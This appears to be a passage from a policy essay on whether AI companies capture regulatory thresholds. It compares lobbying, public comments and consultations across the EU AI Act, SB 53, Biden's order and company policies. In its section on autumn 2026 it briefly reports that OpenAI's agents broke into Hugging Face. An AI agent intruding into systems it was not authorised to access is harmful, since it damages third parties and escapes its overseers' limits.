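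Bank supervisors could also check the industry's claims with their own economists and with data they had the legal power to demand. The Basel Committee's independent forecast let outsiders see how much the banks' estimate differed from the regulators', although it didn't save the stricter rule. An AI regulator that wants an independent check on an unreleased model has to run its tests on the developer's own system.

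## Which explanation fits the AI cases?

AI policy researchers have mostly recorded how companies try to influence officials and have seldom checked whether the companies succeed. Their work gives a good picture of who is trying, but only indirect evidence on whether low salience or unequal intensity better explains the AI cases.

### How experts describe companies' influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, campaign groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. They contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

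| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems, measures and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whom officials listen to | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and executives | 7 |
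| Media capture | Influence what journalists report | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay a decision or a standard | 1 |

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than officials do. A British think-tank expert thought this focus on detail also sidelined other groups with a stake in the decision. These accounts fit dependence on experts better than low salience, because the officials in them are paying attention and still lose the argument.

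Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about rules being too weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using AI rules to affect competition.

The counts show how often experts mentioned a channel, which may differ from how well it works. The interviews took place before most threshold decisions, and the list covered only industry. Wei was then a fellow at RAND, whose researchers had helped write Biden's reporting rules, but the interviews were not designed to detect that kind of influence.

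Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted companies' and governments' methods into 27 mechanisms and found 249 examples in 100 news articles. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. News articles are also a poor source for studying quiet decisions, which get little press coverage. Dickinson cites a 2025 paper by Metcalf on why AI rules are especially prone to capture, but a general tendency doesn't show that anyone captured a particular rule.

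### Lobbyists and public comments

More than 3,500 federal lobbyists in the United States, about a quarter of the total, worked on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Their number had risen 168 per cent in three years. Moore (2026) reports in *AI Boom on K Street* that they work overwhelmingly for corporate interests. The count gives equal weight to a lobbyist who mentioned AI in one filing and one who worked on nothing else. It shows that businesses care about AI and can pay for lobbying, but it doesn't show what they asked for.

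*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. It tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, and found the opposite pattern. In its model, a business comment of typical length cites about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cites nearly ten. Universities cite research articles about eight times as often as businesses do.

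Trade associations cite legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, so companies may be leaving the formal argument to their associations. Companies can also supply figures from their own systems without citing anything, or save their evidence for private meetings. Tran and colleagues conclude only that public comments by themselves don't seem to be a route to this kind of capture. They removed more than 10,000 short submissions, about 80 per cent of them from individuals, so most of what ordinary people wrote is missing from their data.

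They did not compare requests with outcomes, but they cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In that study, about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may answer a comment mainly to protect itself in court.

The nearest thing to a comparison of requests and outcomes on AI is Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, who examined one consultation in each of three countries:

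| Country and subject | Submissions | How the government sought them | What it did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, models with downloadable parameters (2024) | 326 | Speeches and an official notice with 52 sub-questions | Published a report that did not show how the comments had influenced it |
| Australia, responsible AI (2023) | 510 | Two months, a discussion paper, roundtables and an online town hall | Explained its response and set up a temporary expert group |
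| Colombia, a national plan for AI (2024) | 73 | Just over a week, through an online form | Published the final plan six days later, with the same structure as the draft |

Aaronson and Moreno judge that none of the three governments really changed its policy in response. This may be too harsh on Australia, and officials can act on a comment without recording it. Australia received about one submission for every 50,000 people, compared with about one per million in the United States. Australia made more effort to reach people, and its consultation overlapped with an official inquiry into Robodebt, a scandal over an automated system that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The consultations also covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but greater awareness seems to have raised participation about twentyfold without much effect on policy.

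### The cases side by side

The table below applies the same questions to the thresholds whose histories are known in some detail. Its column on requests is based on public and leaked documents, so it may be wrong about what companies really wanted. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private.

| Case | Public attention at the time | Who cared most | What they asked for | What they got | What publicity changed |
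|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU's 10^25 threshold | High for the dispute over foundation models, low for the number | AI companies; safety researchers and campaigners | Companies: no compute threshold. Researchers and campaigners: a compute threshold | A compute threshold that developers can rebut | Unknown |
| Biden's 2023 order | Some for the order, very little for 10^26 | RAND researchers and White House staff | RAND: reporting duties. One RAND researcher also wanted licensing | Reporting duties without licensing | Nothing known; reports of RAND's part in the drafting came after the signing |
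| EU rule on modified models | Very low | Microsoft, banks and software companies | No new duties for routine changes | A much higher threshold for large models, using a formula that none of them seems to have proposed | Nothing known |
| European standards committee | Very low | Large technology companies; their critics on the committee | Companies: the existing international standard. Critics: a text about risks to people | A new text about risks to people, in which providers set their own measurable goals | The Ombudsman encouraged more openness; no known change to a standard |
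| SB 53's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries | High for AI bills, lower for the figure | AI companies; people worried about AI | Companies: higher figures. The others: lower ones | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | After a leak in 2026, Anthropic said it was probably time to re-evaluate the figure in its own draft bill |
| Classified US benchmark | High for the order, none possible for the threshold | Security officials and AI companies | Some companies: a review of about 14 days. On the threshold: unknown | A voluntary review of up to 30 days. The threshold is secret | Unknown |
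| Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Low when Anthropic revised it, higher by November 2026 | Anthropic; safety researchers | METR: better evidence for Anthropic's conclusions | Some changes to the analysis, while Anthropic kept the final decision | Anthropic promised a report on where it stood |

### Did companies capture these thresholds?

The European threshold is the clearest evidence against capture by companies, because negotiators adopted it even though Google and several European firms wanted no compute threshold. One of the European experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also described attempts by industry to raise compute thresholds so that the Act's definition of advanced models would cover fewer of them. Another expert said that 77 per cent of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. The French company Mistral had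 Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, lobbying for an exemption.

Small non-commercial groups did fairly well. RAND's researchers helped write the American reporting duties, and European researchers and campaigners got the kind of threshold they had argued for. On the standards committee, the critics of the international text prevailed even though industry had a larger presence, but they needed the Commission's support.

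Some people see such groups as useful allies of industry. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. The theory doesn't fit the EU's compute threshold, because the companies fought that threshold. It fits SB 53 a little better, since Anthropic and several safety groups supported the law. The fit is still imperfect because the law spares small competitors.

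Copying explains some values better than lobbying does. The 10^26 figure went from a research paper or a common habit of thought into Biden's order, and from there into bills in California, New York and Congress, without anyone needing to lobby for it at each step. Copying can still serve an interest, because the copier chooses which precedent to follow, as Anthropic did when it used SB 53's casualty figure to limit an emergency power.

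Expertise probably explains most of the EU's rule on modified models. Companies wanted a looser rule, but the Commission also had a sound technical reason to compare a modification with the size of the original model. Because the lobbying and the technical argument both supported a looser rule, we can't tell from the outcome which of them persuaded officials.

The best candidates for capture don't involve well-known numerical thresholds. One of them, a change to SB 53, comes close to passing Carpenter and Moss's test. Bommasani and colleagues advised keeping thresholds easy to update, which is a public statement of what the public interest requires and is open to dispute. Legislators moved SB 53 away from that advice when they dropped the Attorney General's power of revision. But the case fails the last part of the test because nobody has published evidence of who asked for the change.

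Anthropic's research threshold raises a different problem, because the company writes it and has no official to persuade. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, describes a similar situation in Europe, where the AI Act relies more heavily on standards and codes than earlier EU product rules did and leaves providers considerable discretion over how to comply. Companies have less need to capture a rule that already gives them this discretion.

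### The argument for low salience

The EU's Code of Practice provides the strongest argument for the low-salience explanation. In early 2025, CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* warned that many people outside Europe had stopped following the AI Act because they thought it was settled. But the Code's drafters were still deciding what the Act would require of the largest models.

The companies were still following the drafting closely. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach". The third draft, published on 11 March (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), made measures on several risks voluntary, including risks to fundamental rights and the use of models to create images of child sexual abuse. Euronews (2025) reports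 that the US government also pressed the Commission over the Code. According to Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks. This sequence fits Culpepper's theory, which predicts that business gains ground once public argument over a law gives way to quiet drafting.

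But the groups that lost knew what was happening. That April, civil society participants sent the Commission a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), protesting against making these measures voluntary. The final Code appeared three months later, and Birhane and colleagues describe its protections for human rights as optional. Low salience didn't stop these groups from acting, but it may explain why officials could disregard them, since few voters would ever have heard of the appendix that listed these risks.

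The companies did not get everything they wanted either. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on the technology industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, still criticised the third draft for overreach. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups called the Code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters deferred too much to companies.

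The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also don't fit the idea that low attention alone decides such questions. Almost nobody outside the field was reading them, so by that explanation Microsoft should have got what it wanted on both modified models and synthetic data, but it succeeded only on modified models.

### The argument for unequal intensity

Polls find plenty of concern about AI. A 2025 Pew poll, which the R Street Institute cites, found that 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 per cent rated its benefits as high. In a British survey from the same year, which Birhane and colleagues cite, 72 per cent said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI.

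These answers measure how many people are worried, not how much they would give up for stricter rules. Neither question had people rank AI against jobs, taxes or health care, or say whether they would change their vote over it. Someone can sincerely want stricter rules and never base a vote on them. Many of these views may also be unsettled. In a 2023 international survey cited by Aaronson and Moreno, people preferred that AI companies regulate AI, but only 21 per cent trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

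What people do is a better guide to how strongly they feel. If 57 per cent of American adults are worried, about 150 million people are. The American consultation on open models drew comments from 241 individuals, or roughly one for every 600,000 worried adults. The comparison is rough because the consultation came a year before the poll and concerned a narrow question that few people had heard about. It still shows how poorly a poll predicts who will take part.

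Unequal intensity explains why small groups without a commercial stake could succeed. People who feared a catastrophe had a strong reason to work on a dull definition, as did companies whose products were at risk. It also explains why more attention in Australia led to more submissions, but still from only a tiny fraction of the population.

The theory explains the Code less well, however. Rights groups and safety researchers both cared a great deal, yet the third draft kept the duties on safety researchers' main concerns, such as loss of control, and made those on discrimination optional. Safety researchers were in a stronger position because the drafters included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung. Companies may also have had less reason to resist the safety duties, because several already tested for such risks. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies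 may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to match it.

Intensity is also a weak explanation for the exact value of 10^25, because no group seems to have spent much effort arguing for it over the neighbouring powers of ten. The companies cared intensely and had far more money than the campaigners, but they lost the argument over whether to have a compute threshold.

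### When attention helps people who already care

The two explanations together fit the cases better than either does alone. Publicity seems to matter most when it reaches people who already care about a threshold and understand it well enough to object.

The leak of Anthropic's draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, is the best example. Anthropic said it was probably time to re-evaluate the harm threshold, but only after lawyers and AI writers had read the text and objected. A few well-informed critics were enough, without most of the public taking part, but they had to see the draft first.

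In the other cases, one of the two conditions was weaker, and neither effort achieved much. Australia's consultation drew unusual public attention, but no organised group seems to have used it to demand a particular threshold. The groups that signed the letter about the Code were organised and well informed, but got little public attention. These are only three cases, and they differ in many other ways. For example, Anthropic was revising its own proposal, which is far easier than getting 27 governments to change a rule.

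Under this combined explanation, one can always say after a campaign fails that it needed more attention or more committed supporters, so the explanation is only useful if someone measures both beforehand. It also can't explain the classified benchmark, which has both press coverage and determined critics. The critics aren't allowed to know the benchmark's threshold, so they can't say whether it is too high or too low.

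### Did the attention of autumn 2026 reach the thresholds?

AI safety became much more prominent in American politics after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. In September, Newsom ordered a review of California's rules, and Trump signed the White House Accord with six companies. If thresholds had stayed lax because of low salience, this should have been a good time to change them.

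By early December, none of the public values in the table had changed, and the government had given no sign that it would publish its classified threshold.

Other technical details did get attention. California's experts recommended to the governor that companies report more incidents, report them sooner, and disclose the compute they use to automate AI research, but the law did not change.

A shorter deadline may have been easier to propose than a new compute threshold because it is easy to see why 48 hours is better than 15 days after a break-in. Lowering the 10^26 threshold would have required someone to explain what it measures and to know which models it missed. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models provided some of that knowledge, but not until 4 December.

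Three months is too short to judge a legislature, so the lack of new values is only weak evidence against the salience explanation. The hack also made people both more worried and better informed, so if California does adopt the recommendations, either could be the reason.

### Publishing drafts and paying representatives

If low salience is the main problem, officials should publish their drafts and explain their choices. California's expert report shows what this can achieve. Everyone who commented on compute thresholds in response to the draft accepted that the thresholds had serious flaws, but some wanted to keep them and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly. In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on compute and added distillation and more efficient training to the discussion. They also published a summary of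 the objections and a list of their changes.

The summary doesn't attribute individual comments, so outsiders can't match each commenter's requests with the results. The better argument didn't change the compute threshold either. SB 53 combined compute with revenue, which is consistent with the report's advice against using compute alone, but it kept the threshold at 10^26 operations.

Publication also let civil society groups compare the third draft of the EU's Code with the second and object to the changes, but they could not make the drafters restore the removed material. Similarly, the Commission's footnote explaining its choice of 10^23 as the threshold for general-purpose models lets readers see that the reasoning is partly circular, but someone still has to read the footnote and challenge the reasoning.

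Publishing a draft does little good if officials don't give people time to comment, as in Colombia, or don't explain what they did with the comments, as in the United States. Aaronson and Moreno recommend advertising consultations widely, giving people clearer background material and showing how officials responded. These measures would help most where people would care about the issue if they knew about it.

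If unequal intensity is the main problem, the public needs representatives whose job is to participate consistently. The EU already funds four organisations to do this on its standards committees. Their grants total about €4.2 million a year, while the technology industry is estimated to spend about 36 times as much on lobbying the EU. The two sums cover different work, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the imbalance.

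The results so far are modest. The consumer organisation ANEC pressed for clear requirements in the quality standard, but nobody has shown how the standard would have differed without that pressure.

Wei and colleagues suggest several ways to counter industry influence, including public advocates, non-industry funding for researchers, and early access to the process for outside groups. They also want governments to build their own technical expertise. This is hard when most of the expertise is in companies. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticises the British and American government institutes for AI safety because industry set, or helped to set, many of their standards for validating tests. One of the companies involved was Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers.

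None of these bodies seems to have used both remedies. The European standards committee includes paid representatives, but it keeps its working drafts and the names of its members' employers private. The Code's drafters published three drafts, but the civil society groups that read them apparently had to cover their own costs.
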